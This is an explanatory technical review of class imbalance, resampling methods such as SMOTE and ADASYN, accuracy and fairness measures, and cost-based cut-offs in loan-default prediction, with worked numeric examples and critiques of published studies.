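# Class imbalance and feature selection in loan-default prediction, and their effects on fairness between applicant groups

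## How default prediction works and how its errors are counted

Credit scoring means using what a lender knows about an applicant to estimate how likely they are to default, or fail to repay a loan. Lenders have long used statistics for this and increasingly use machine learning. They fit a model to the records of past borrowers and then apply it to new applicants. Since most borrowers repay, the records contain few defaults. This is called class imbalance, and model builders can correct for it in several ways. They also choose which facts about applicants the model may use, which is called feature selection. Both choices affect the model's accuracy and can change how often it wrongly rejects women compared with men, or young applicants compared with older ones. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) reports that outstanding retail credit in the US exceeded $4.1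 trillion in 2020 and that credit scoring models play a major role in approving it.

### From past loans to a decision

Default prediction starts with a table that has one row per past loan or account. Most columns hold features, the facts the model may use, and one column records whether the borrower defaulted. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) is a typical public example, with 30,000 Taiwanese card accounts from 2005. Its 23 features include the credit limit, the client's sex, education, marital status and age, and six months of repayment status, bills and payments. Sex, age and marital status are protected attributes in the US, where the law restricts lenders from basing decisions on them.

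A training algorithm searches for the combination of features that best separates past defaulters from past repayers. In logistic regression, the traditional method, that combination is a weighted sum, which a fixed formula converts into a number between 0 and 1. Newer methods, such as boosted decision trees, build it from many small if-then rules. For a new applicant the result is a probability of default, or PD. (A lender's own table has outcomes only for people it approved, since nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.)

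The simplest way for a lender to use a predicted probability of default (PD) is to set a cut-off, for example by refusing every applicant above 15% and approving the rest. A lender can also use the PD to set a price. Suppose, for simplicity, that the lender loses the whole principal on a default and pays nothing for its own funds. On one-year loans with a PD of 5%, interest from the 95% who repay must cover the losses on the other 5%, so the lender breaks even at an interest rate of 5/95, or 5.3%. At a PD of 15%, the break-even rate is 17.6%. The lender therefore needs accurate PDs to set prices, whereas a cut-off mostly depends on ranking applicants correctly.

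### What counts as a default, and how rare it is

The European banking rules on *Capital Requirements* define a borrower as in default when the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely without steps such as seizing collateral, or when the borrower is more than 90 days past due on a material debt. Supervisors may extend the 90 days to 180 for some exposures, including those secured on homes. Credit models usually add a time window, so default might mean being 90 days overdue at some point within 12 months.

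The definition of default can change the class imbalance by a factor of about ten. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, studied 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and counted people as defaulters if they fell 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. By that measure, a score of 620, a common threshold for prime-rate loans, corresponded to a default rate of 18%, or 4.6 repayers per defaulter. The chance of default on an individual new loan at that score was about 2%, or 49 repayers per defaulter. Hardt et al. chose the broader definition because the higher rate made the differences between fairness criteria easier to see. That is reasonable for an illustration, but it understates the imbalance a loan officer would face.

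Researchers mostly test their methods on a handful of public datasets. Raimundo used four of them in *Measuring fairness of synthetic minority oversampling on credit datasets* (2023), and Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann used the same four and three others. The imbalance ratio in the last column is the number of good payers per bad payer.

| Dataset | Raimundo: records, bad payers | Kozodoi and colleagues: records, defaults | Imbalance ratio (from Raimundo's shares) |
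|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit (consumer loans) | 150,000, 6.7% | 307,511, 8% | 13.9 |
| PAKDD (data mining competition) | 39,988, 19.8% | 50,000, 26% | 4.1 |
| Taiwan credit cards | 30,000, 22% | 23,531, 23% | 3.5 |
| German Credit | 1,000, 30% | 1,000, 30% | 2.3 |

The two versions of Home Credit don't match. The size and default rate that Raimundo reports are the same as those of another competition dataset, Give Me Some Credit, which has 150,000 loans and 7% defaults in Kozodoi and colleagues' table. A mislabelled row or a subsample could explain the discrepancy. Kozodoi and colleagues also use data from a UK lender, which are more imbalanced than any dataset above, with 4% defaults, or 24 good payers for each bad one.

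The 30% default rate in German Credit is an artefact of sampling. The data come from loans of 1973 to 1975 and heavily oversample the bad ones, according to *South German Credit* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2019), a corrected release of the same data. The original release also has severe coding errors. One variable combines sex with marital status and gives single men the same code as women who are not single, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris and colleagues, 2022) points out that users of the original are led to believe they can. For instance, *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022) reports default rates of 35.16% for 310 women and 27.68% for 690 men, but the 310 probably include single men. Gaps between the sexes in this dataset therefore deserve little weight.

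The best-known public data on US mortgages, collected under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), do not include defaults. Lenders report the loans they make and buy, plus applications that end without a loan, for example because the lender denied them or the applicant withdrew, as the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explains in a review of the rule (CFPB, 2023). The CFPB's *Summary of 2023 Data on Mortgage Lending* covers 5,113 institutions and 48 data points on applicants, properties and transactions. A model trained on HMDA outcomes predicts whether a lender will refuse an applicant. If lenders discriminated in the past, an accurate model of their refusals will reproduce that discrimination.

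### Four outcomes, and who pays for the errors

Take 10,000 applicants, of whom 500 (5%) would default, and a model whose cut-off leads to 1,000 refusals.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 8,800 (correct approval) | 700 (false rejection) |
| Would default | 200 (missed default) | 300 (correct refusal) |

The false rejection rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the model rejects, here 700 of 9,500, or 7.4%. The missed default rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves, here 200 of 500, or 40%.

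A false rejection mainly hurts the applicant, who loses a loan they would have repaid, while the lender loses only its profit on that loan. A missed default costs the lender much more. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, the lender breaks even at a default rate of 18%, so one missed default costs it as much as 82/18, or about 4.6, false rejections. Missed defaults also hurt borrowers. Kozodoi and colleagues stress that a borrower who cannot repay ends up in debt and with worse access to credit, which can hurt more than a refusal. Unlike college admission, then, loan approval is not always good for the applicant.

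### Measures of accuracy

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is nearly useless here. A lender that approved all 10,000 applicants would be right 9,500 times, an accuracy of 95%. The model in the table is right 9,100 times, or 91%, so it scores worse than approving everyone, even though it cuts the default rate among approved loans from 5% to 2.2%.

Studies of credit scoring therefore report other measures:

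- Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defaulters refused and the share of repayers approved. The model above scores 76% (the average of 60% and 92.6%), and approving everyone scores 50%.
- ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher PD than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
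- PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision (the share of refused applicants who would default) across all levels of recall (the share of defaulters refused). A random ranking scores about the default rate, so 0.05 in this example.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the PD and the outcome, with default as 1 and repayment as 0. Lower is better, though a model that gave everyone a PD of 5% would already score 0.0475.

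ROC-AUC and PR-AUC depend only on how the model ranks applicants. Doubling every PD would leave both unchanged but worsen the Brier score. This matters because some corrections for imbalance, such as using SMOTE to add artificial defaulters to the training data, can inflate the PDs.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that PR-AUC is not always the better measure when positives are rare, though many machine-learning papers state that it is. Both measures can be computed from the false rejection rates found by using each defaulter's PD in turn as the cut-off. ROC-AUC is one minus the average of these rates. PR-AUC divides each rate by the share of all applicants above that cut-off, averages the results, multiplies the average by the share of applicants who repay, and subtracts the product from one. The division gives extra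 weight to mistakes among the highest PDs. Whether a lender wants that weighting depends on how it uses the scores, not on how rare defaults are.

Because of this weighting, choosing models by PR-AUC tends to improve the ranking first in the group with more defaulters, since that group has more members among the high PDs. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with positive rates of 5% and 1%, and at each step kept the best of 15 random reshufflings of the scores. Choosing by ROC-AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by PR-AUC improved it in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group. They also ran tests on four real datasets, none about lending. The results matched the predicted pattern where the groups' positive rates were further apart, but were mixed where the rates were similar.

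### Measures of fairness between groups

Suppose the applicants in the table above are group A, and a disadvantaged group B of the same size has a default rate of 10%, compared with 5% for group A. Suppose also that the model refuses 600 of group B's 1,000 defaulters and 1,400 of its 9,000 repayers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 90% | 80% |
| False rejection rate | 7.4% | 15.6% |
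| Missed default rate | 40% | 40% |
| Defaulters among the refused | 30% | 30% |
| Defaulters among the approved | 2.2% | 5.0% |

The approval ratio is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's, here 80/90, or 0.89. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the lowest acceptable value. Requiring equal approval rates is called demographic parity, statistical parity or independence. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could meet this requirement by approving applicants likely to repay in one group and random applicants in the other. They also object that, when default rates differ between the groups, the requirement rules out even a model that predicts every default correctly.

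Their alternative, equal opportunity, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group, which means equal false rejection rates. Here the gap is 8.2 percentage points, and a reliable borrower in group B is twice as likely to be refused as one in group A, although the approval ratio looks acceptable. Equalized odds also requires equal missed default rates. Kozodoi and colleagues call this criterion separation and consider it the most suitable for lending because it accounts for both kinds of error and allows approval rates to differ.

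Studies combine the two error-rate gaps in equalized odds into a single number in different ways, and some of these can hide differences between groups. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues, 2024) adds the absolute sizes of the two gaps. The formula of Kozodoi and colleagues keeps their signs, so the gaps can cancel. If a model made both kinds of error 10 percentage points more often in group B, that formula would give zero, the same value as for perfect equality.

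Calibration within groups requires PDs to match actual default rates in each group. Among applicants with a PD of 10%, about 10% of those in group A and about 10% of those in group B should default. Otherwise, a lender has a reason to treat two people with the same PD differently according to their group. But false rejection rates can still be very unequal when PDs are calibrated, which is why Kozodoi and colleagues think less of this family of criteria, which they call sufficiency.

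All these measures use only group, score and outcome, so they cannot distinguish between some situations that differ in important ways. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations in which the statistics of group, score and outcome are identical. The most accurate score relies on a stand-in for group membership in the first, and in the second on something like income, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ between the groups. Judging these situations therefore takes some knowledge of what the features mean.

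### Why the criteria conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a model's PDs generally cannot meet three conditions at once: the PDs are calibrated within each group, defaulters have the same average PD in both groups, and repayers have the same average PD in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal default rates or the model predicts perfectly.

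With calibration, the average PD in each group equals the group's default rate, *p*. Suppose also that the average PD of defaulters, *x*, is the same in both groups, and so is the average PD of repayers, *y*. Then *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* in each group. This equation is linear in *p*, so two different default rates can both satisfy it only if every value of *p* does. That requires *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that coming close to meeting all the conditions requires nearly equal default rates or nearly perfect prediction.

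Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a matching result for decisions at a cut-off, while studying scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In lending terms, with *p* as the default rate and *v* as the share of defaulters among the refused, the formula is:

$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot (1 - \text{missed default rate})$$

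Groups A and B have the same *v* (30%) and the same missed default rate (40%). Only the default rate *p* differs, and the formula gives a false rejection rate of 7.4% for A and 15.6% for B. The lender could move one group's cut-off to equalize the false rejection rates, but then *v* or the missed default rate would have to differ between the groups. The gap is smaller when the groups' default rates are closer. If B's default rate were 5.5% instead of 10%, its false rejection rate would be 8.1%, and few people would notice the difference from A's.

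### Which class is positive

Software and papers define error rates relative to a positive class, but in credit they don't agree on which class that is. If default is positive, a false positive is the rejection of someone who would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues, Kozodoi and colleagues and *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* all code repayment as 1, the positive class, so their false positives are loans to people who default.

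Giang Thi Thu and colleagues treat good credit as the positive class in German Credit but bad credit as the positive class in PAKDD. They give PAKDD's ratio of positives to negatives as 2.83 to 1, which would mean that 74% of those borrowers were bad payers. Kozodoi and colleagues report 26% bad payers, which suggests that the ratio is reversed.

Whether default or repayment is coded as the positive class can reverse a conclusion about fairness. Equal opportunity compares true positive rates between groups. With repayment as positive, the rates for groups A and B differ by 8.2 points. With default as positive, the true positive rate is the share of defaulters caught, which is 60% in both groups, so the model appears perfectly fair by this measure. Predictive parity compares the share of positive predictions that are correct. That share is 30% in both groups when default is positive, but differs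 (97.8% against 95.0%) when repayment is positive. ROC-AUC, balanced accuracy and the Brier score are the same under either coding, but PR-AUC changes. A random ranking that scores 0.05 with default as positive scores 0.95 with repayment as positive.

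## Correcting for the rarity of defaults

Model builders usually respond to class imbalance by resampling the training data or weighting its classes. But when a model performs badly, the cause is often something other than the low share of defaulters. The cut-off may be badly chosen, the data may contain too few defaulters in total, or the defaulters may look just like repayers. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

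### When rarity does harm

Most software predicts default only when the probability of default (PD) is above 0.5. Where 5% of applicants default, a good model may give even its riskiest applicants a PD of 30%, so at that cut-off the lender would refuse nobody. *Data Presentation Over Architecture* (2026) reports that four standard models reached accuracies of 87–92% on two loan datasets, but that three of them predicted no defaults on the Home Credit data. Such models may still rank applicants well, in which case the lender only has to lower the cut-off. A lender would rarely want a cut-off of 0.5 anyway. The lender in Hardt and colleagues' example breaks even at a default rate of 18%.

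Having few defaulters in absolute terms is a more serious handicap than having a high ratio of repayers to defaulters. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of an Asymmetric Adjusted Activation Function for Class Imbalance Credit Scoring*, deleted defaulters at random from four public credit datasets to raise this imbalance ratio. They stopped at 300 repayers per defaulter in the two larger datasets and 120 in the two smaller ones, because beyond those points too few defaulters remained to train on. By their counts, that left roughly 470 and 710 defaulters in the larger datasets, and 195 and 55 in the smaller ones. The workable ratio therefore depended on the size of the dataset. A lender with a million loans and a 1% default rate has 10,000 defaulters to learn from, despite an imbalance ratio of 99. A lender with 2,000 loans and a 5% default rate has only 100, and copying their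 records adds no new information.

Overlap between the classes is harder to see, and the imbalance ratio is a poor guide to it. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey of SMOTE and its variants, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) measured overlap in 238 two-class prediction tasks. They looked at the five nearest neighbours of every record in the rarer class and calculated the share of these records that were either borderline, with a fairly even mix of neighbours, or outliers, with neighbours only from the other class. The share was 0.81 for the numeric version of German Credit, against a median of 0.57, although that dataset has only 2.3 good payers per bad one. Across all the tasks, the rank correlation between this share and the imbalance ratio was only 0.25. If two applicants have the same income, debts and payment history, and one of them defaults after losing a job, changing the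 mix of classes will not distinguish them, so the lender needs more informative features.

### Deleting and copying records

If 500 of a lender's 10,000 past loans defaulted, the imbalance ratio is 19 repaid loans to each default. Random undersampling keeps all 500 defaulters and a random selection of repayers, for example 500 of the 9,500. Training becomes much faster, but the lender discards about 95% of its records of repayers. It can discard fewer by keeping, say, three repayers per defaulter.

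Some methods delete particular repayers instead of random ones. Edited nearest neighbours (ENN) removes records whose neighbours mostly belong to the other class. Another method finds Tomek links, pairs of records from opposite classes that are each other's nearest neighbours, and deletes either the repayer or both records. These methods clean up the border between the classes more than they balance their sizes, so researchers often combine them with SMOTE, as in SMOTE-ENN and SMOTE-Tomek.

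Random oversampling instead copies defaulters at random until there are, say, 9,500 of them. This loses no data but adds no new information. Decision trees are especially prone to overfit the copies, because a tree divides the data into boxes, and 19 copies of one unusual defaulter look like strong evidence for a tiny box around that person. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) demonstrated the effect in *SMOTE*, using mammography data with 260 positive cases among 11,183. Trees trained on heavily copied data grew much larger than trees trained on artificial records, and they recognised fewer of the positive cases.

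### Creating artificial defaulters

SMOTE, which Chawla and colleagues proposed as the alternative to copying, creates new defaulters between existing ones. For a defaulter with features $x_i$, it finds the five most similar defaulters, picks one of them at random, $x_j$, and places a new record on the line between the two:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad \lambda \text{ uniform on } 0 \text{ to } 1$$

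It repeats this until there are enough artificial defaulters. (The pseudo-code in the original paper draws a new $\lambda$ for every feature, which would scatter the points over a rectangle. The paper's text and the survey's formula both describe a line.)

Suppose defaulter A earned $2,000 a month and spent 80% of it on debt payments, while defaulter B earned $6,000 and spent 20%. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the new income is 2,000 + 0.4 × (6,000 − 2,000) = $3,600, and the new debt ratio is 0.80 + 0.4 × (0.20 − 0.80) = 0.56. Many credit datasets also hold the payments themselves, and SMOTE interpolates them too:

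| | Monthly income | Monthly debt payments | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulter A | $2,000 | $1,600 | 0.80 |
| Defaulter B | $6,000 | $1,200 | 0.20 |
| Artificial defaulter | $3,600 | $1,440 | 0.56 |

No such borrower can exist, since payments of $1,440 on an income of $3,600 make a debt ratio of 0.40. Dropping the payments column would hide the contradiction, but the other two figures would then imply payments of $2,016, more than either real borrower made. Whole numbers cause a similar problem, since a borrower with one dependant and a borrower with two can produce a synthetic borrower with 1.4, which the lender has to round.

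The lender also has to put the features on a common scale first. In raw units, the distance between A and B is almost exactly 4,000, all of it from income. Even a difference in debt ratio from 0 to 1 would hardly affect which defaulters count as neighbours.

An artificial defaulter can be unrealistic even when its values are calculated correctly. Defaulter A was poor and deep in debt, while defaulter B was comfortably off and perhaps fell ill. They may be neighbours only because the lender has so few defaulters, and most people with features between theirs may repay. SMOTE ignores repayers when it draws the line between A and B. One research group tested for this problem by hiding some of the majority records, oversampling the minority, and checking which real records the artificial ones were closest to. According to Intharah and colleagues, the artificial minority records often lay closer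 to the hidden majority records. The survey rates this evidence as limited because it all comes from one group. When there are very many defaulters, neighbours are so close together that SMOTE produces near-copies. A recent theoretical paper cited in the survey proves this for SMOTE's default settings.

Categories such as housing or occupation have no midpoint, so Chawla and colleagues propose a version of SMOTE that handles them, called *SMOTE-NC* (for "nominal and continuous"). It calculates the standard deviation of each numeric feature among defaulters and takes the median, $M$. When it measures the distance between two defaulters, it adds $M^2$ under the square root for each categorical feature on which they differ. If they differ by 3, 4 and 2 on three numeric features and also on two categorical ones, their distance is $\sqrt{9 + 16 + 4 + 2M^2}$. The artificial record takes the most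 common category among the nearest neighbours, so an occupation that is rare among defaulters will seldom be chosen and becomes rarer still in the enlarged data. On the one dataset where they tried it, US census records, SMOTE-NC ranked people worse than plain undersampling did. SMOTE on the numeric features alone did no better than undersampling either, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that this was because the artificial records overlapped with the majority class.

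ADASYN changes how many artificial records each defaulter produces. Chia (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sets out the steps. For each defaulter, find the $k$ nearest records of either class and calculate $r_i$, the share of them that are repayers. If the lender wants $G$ artificial records in total, defaulter $i$ produces

$$g_i = G \cdot \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

Suppose three defaulters have 5, 3 and 0 repayers among their five nearest neighbours, and the lender wants 16 new records. The values of $r$ are 1, 0.6 and 0, so the defaulters produce 10, 6 and 0 records. The aim is to add data where the classes are hard to separate, but the most records come from the defaulter surrounded entirely by repayers, whose own record may reflect bad luck or a data error. Borderline-SMOTE, a related method, excludes such cases by generating records only from defaulters with at least one non-repayer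 among their neighbours and repayers making up at least half.

Lenders should not treat data from any of these methods as anonymous. Each artificial record lies on a line between two real ones, so an attacker can look for real records where several lines meet. The survey describes an attack that recovered an average of 85% of the real minority records from purely artificial data, with no false matches.

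### Class weights and balanced ensembles

Class weights leave the data alone and change the penalty for errors. Logistic regression and boosted trees usually minimise the log loss, which with a weight $w$ on defaulters becomes

$$L = -\sum_i \big[\, w\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\big]$$

where $p_i$ is the PD and $y_i$ is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. Without weights, giving a PD of 5% to someone who defaults costs 3.0, and giving it to someone who repays costs 0.05. With the common choice of $w$ equal to the imbalance ratio, here 19, the first cost rises to 57. In logistic regression this has exactly the same effect as having 19 copies of every defaulter, with no extra records to store. Weighting also inflates the PDs just as copying does, and *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that the damage grew steadily with the amount of oversampling.

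Other methods change the loss in subtler ways. Focal loss gives less weight to records the model already predicts well. Li and colleagues combined it with a shift in the sigmoid, the curve that turns a raw score into a PD, and made the size of the shift depend on the imbalance ratio. They report that the combined method generally outperformed standard boosted trees and several other models.

Balanced ensembles waste less data than simple undersampling. An ensemble combines many models, often decision trees. In a balanced ensemble, each model trains on a different balanced sample. In the example, every model would use all 500 defaulters and a new random sample of 500 repayers. After 50 models, about 93% of the repayers would have appeared in at least one sample. Boosting, which builds models in sequence and trains each one to correct earlier mistakes, can be adapted in similar ways. RUSBoost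 undersamples the repayers in every round, and SMOTEBoost adds artificial defaulters.

### Whether the remedies improve the ranking

The evidence in the original SMOTE paper was modest. Chawla and colleagues compared SMOTE plus undersampling with undersampling alone, using decision trees on eight datasets, none of them about lending. Even with the best amount of SMOTE for each dataset, ROC-AUC rose by only 0.001 to 0.008. They compared SMOTE with lowering the trees' cut-off on only one dataset, where SMOTE did better at every point of the ROC curve.

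Kovács (2019), in *An empirical comparison and evaluation of minority oversampling techniques*, found larger gains over no resampling. He tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets with four learning algorithms: nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, a single decision tree and a small neural network. Plain SMOTE raised average ROC-AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 with the support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 with the tree. The best of the 85 methods for each algorithm beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009. But Kovács did not test random forests or boosted trees, which are now common in credit scoring, or compare oversampling with class weights or a tuned cut-off.

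Intharah and colleagues ran a benchmark that included all of these. It covered 110 datasets, six learners and 14 ways of handling imbalance, each tested with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation. In each round, they divided the data into five parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other four. SMOTE could run on 106 of the datasets, giving 636 dataset-learner pairs. The table shows how often SMOTE beat no resampling.

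| Measure | Share of pairs in which SMOTE won |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% |

G-mean is the square root of the product of two shares: defaulters refused and repayers approved. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Unlike ROC-AUC and PR-AUC, G-mean and F1 depend on the cut-off. SMOTE therefore seems to have changed where the split between refusals and approvals fell much more than how well the models ranked the records.

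The model from the earlier example refuses 60% of defaulters and approves 92.6% of repayers, which gives it a G-mean of 0.75. If only 5% of defaulters, and almost no repayers, had a PD above 0.5, its G-mean at a cut-off of 0.5 would be 0.22, even though it would rank applicants in the same order. Balancing the training data raises the PDs, so many more defaulters pass 0.5 and the G-mean rises sharply. Lowering the cut-off has the same effect without changing the data.

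The benchmark tested this directly by choosing the cut-off within the training data. The next table gives the median difference from SMOTE, where positive numbers mean the alternative did better. The first figure in each cell is for random forests and the second is for boosted trees.

| Alternative to SMOTE | G-mean | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | −0.046 / −0.042 | 0.000 / 0.000 | +0.006 / 0.000 |
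| Tuned cut-off, no resampling | +0.039 / +0.040 | 0.000 / 0.000 | +0.006 / 0.000 |
| Class weights | +0.002 / −0.001 | 0.000 / −0.002 | 0.000 / −0.002 |
| Random oversampling | −0.010 / −0.007 | 0.000 / −0.004 | 0.000 / −0.001 |
| ADASYN | −0.001 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | −0.003 / 0.000 |

The tuned cut-off had some advantage on G-mean because the researchers chose it to maximise that measure. Still, it provided more of the benefit usually credited to SMOTE, and the ranking was as good or slightly better. Tuning the learners as well did not change this pattern.

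Medians near zero can hide differences between individual datasets. In a smaller rerun, Intharah and colleagues grouped related datasets into 30 families. With boosted trees, SMOTE raised PR-AUC by more than 0.01 in ten families and lowered it by more than 0.01 in five. A lender could find that SMOTE helps on its own data, but it couldn't have predicted this. Most of the benchmark's datasets are also small and have few features, unlike a large lender's records.

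The type of learner probably explains most of the disagreement with Kovács. Pruning a single tree tends to remove the few rules that describe a rare class, and adding artificial defaulters makes pruning less likely to remove them. Random forests and boosted trees combine hundreds of trees and already compensate for part of the imbalance. Other studies in the survey support this explanation, including one that found balancing helped weak learners but not strong ones. For TabPFN-3.5, a recent model pretrained on synthetic tables, SMOTE lowered the median ROC-AUC by 0.017 and the median PR-AUC by 0.032 across 38 datasets.

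Papers that propose new oversampling methods report much better results. According to the survey, 68 of 69 such papers rank their own method first. In about half of the 71 experimental studies the survey examined, researchers chose settings using results on the evaluation data, which favours whichever method they tuned most.

### Results on credit data

In an older credit benchmark, *Predicting credit default probabilities using machine learning techniques*, Stelzer (2022) compared 23 models on four datasets with five ways of resampling. Random undersampling and oversampling gave better results than SMOTE and other sophisticated methods, and ensembles clearly outperformed single models.

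Papalamprou reached a similar conclusion with real mortgage data in *Addressing class imbalance in probability-of-default modeling*. Transforming the features on economic grounds made defaulters substantially easier to separate from repayers, and resampling then added little. Boosted trees and a combination of several models performed well without artificial defaulters. These results fit the point about overlap, because better features can separate borrowers who previously looked alike.

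Chia trained boosted trees on 97,243 records from Give Me Some Credit, with different amounts of artificial data. ADASYN gave a small gain, but only when it added a moderate amount.

| Artificial defaulters per real one | Repayers per defaulter | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 0.6727 |
| About 1 | 6.6 | 0.6778 |
| About 2 | 4.5 | 0.6753 |
| About 3 | 3.4 | 0.6694 |

Chia concludes that doubling the number of defaulters works best and that lenders should not aim for equal classes. The evidence for an optimum is weak. The best result beats no augmentation by 0.005 (p = 0.017), but it is the best of nine alternatives tested on a single split of the data, and a standard correction for nine comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.15. Every run also used class weights, so the experiment shows what ADASYN adds to weighting. The models had only six features, none of them about past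 late payments, which may explain why ROC-AUC was so low throughout. The drop in performance at higher amounts of oversampling is a reasonable warning against heavy oversampling as a standard practice.

Some recent credit studies favour resampling more strongly. *Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports its best results with SMOTE-ENN: an F1 of 0.928 and an accuracy of 95.4% on German Credit, and an F1 of 0.789 on the Taiwan credit card data. Both measures depend on the cut-off, so they cannot show whether resampling improved the ranking of applicants. The German Credit result is also surprisingly high for data with so much overlap between good and bad payers.

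*Enhancing Credit Default Prediction Using Boruta Feature Selection and DBSCAN Algorithm* (2025) does report better ranking, with a ROC-AUC of 0.909 for SMOTE-Tomek and 0.897 for both SMOTE and ADASYN. Its proposed models combine resampling with feature selection and a clustering algorithm, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from resampling.

*Data Presentation Over Architecture* found that balancing can improve the ranking from pretrained tabular models, which use a limited set of past loans as examples when they make a prediction. At Home Credit's default rate of 8%, a random selection of 1,000 loans would include about 80 defaulters, while a balanced one has 500. On the paper's second dataset, balanced selections gave a higher ROC-AUC than random ones, both with 1,000 examples and with 50,000. SMOTE harmed a model of this type in Intharah and colleagues' tests, but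 SMOTE adds artificial defaulters, whereas a balanced selection adds real ones that a random selection would have left out.

### Leakage from resampling too early

Researchers evaluate a model on a test set of records that they keep out of training. If they oversample before splitting the data, information about the test records leaks into the training data. Suppose a lender makes 19 copies of every defaulter and then puts a random 30% of the records in the test set. Each defaulter in the test set will have, on average, about 13 identical copies in the training data, so a model that only memorised them would look excellent. SMOTE leaks less obviously, because a synthetic record in the training data might lie on the line between a training defaulter and a test defaulter, very close to the test defaulter.

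Early resampling also leaves the test set with far too many defaulters, which inflates some measures even without data leakage. In the earlier example, 30% of the applicants the model refused would default, so its precision is 30%. If half of the test records were defaulters, its precision would appear to be 89%. F1 and PR-AUC would also rise, but ROC-AUC would not.

This mistake appears to be common. For their survey, Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample of papers that apply resampling to practical problems and examined the full text of 110. AI agents coded the papers under the researchers' rules, and a second, blind pass agreed on 96.4% of the codes. Of the 110 papers, 46 resampled before splitting, 41 reported resampling only the training data, and 23 did not give the order. After weighting by period, the researchers estimate that 37% of applications resample too early (95% interval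 26% to 48%). The sample covers all fields and includes far more medical papers than financial ones, so the rate in credit scoring could differ. In research on preterm birth, more than 20 studies had reported near-perfect predictions, but performance fell sharply when other researchers split the data before resampling.

Chia's study seems to contain an example, although Chia resampled only the training data in the main comparisons. In a separate experiment, Chia used cross-validation to search 2,187 combinations of settings, after ADASYN had already added artificial defaulters to the training data. The best combination had a ROC-AUC of 0.776 in cross-validation but 0.675 on the untouched test set. Chia attributes the gap to overfitting from too much tuning. Leakage seems a better explanation, because artificial defaulters made from the same real people would have ended up in both the training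 and validation parts. The tuned model also scored 0.003 higher on the test set than the untuned model trained without artificial defaulters, so the main problem was the cross-validation estimate.

To avoid leakage, researchers should split the data first and resample only the training part. In cross-validation, they should repeat the resampling within every fold. The same applies to any scaling or feature selection that learns from the data.

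### An order in which to try the remedies

The evidence favours starting with the remedies that change the least:

1. Train a strong model, such as boosted trees, on the data as they are. Choose the cut-off from the costs of the two kinds of error, and check it on records that the model was not trained on. If the lender needs accurate PDs, for instance to set prices, Intharah and colleagues advise against resampling at all.
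2. If the ranking is poor, look for better features and more real defaulters. Older loans or a longer observation period may supply them, provided that the borrowers and products are still comparable.
3. Try class weights, especially with logistic regression or a single tree. Weights smaller than the full imbalance ratio are worth testing too.
4. If there are too many repayers to train on, undersample them, preferably in a balanced ensemble so that most of their records still contribute.
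5. Try random oversampling before SMOTE or ADASYN, and start with moderate amounts. Keep an oversampling method only if it beats the earlier options over several splits, on a measure chosen in advance. Check error rates by group as well, since these can shift even when the overall ranking does not.

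## Calibrating the probabilities and setting the cut-off

A lender can derive its cut-off from the costs of the two kinds of error, but only if its PDs match actual default rates. Resampling to balance the classes distorts the PDs, so a borrower whose PD was 10% before may have one of 50% afterwards. For random undersampling, the size of the change can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The cut-off that follows from costs

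Suppose a lender gains *G* when a borrower repays and loses *L* when a borrower defaults. Approving an applicant with a PD of *p* earns (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, and refusing earns nothing. The lender should therefore refuse when

$$p > \frac{G}{G + L}$$

With a gain of $900 and a loss of $5,100, the cut-off is 900/6,000, or 15%. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two amounts, so doubling the loan, which doubles both, leaves it at 15%.

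The formula can also be used to find the costs that a given cut-off implies. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) point out in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that a doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Likewise, a lender with a cut-off of 10% accepts up to nine false rejections to avoid one default.

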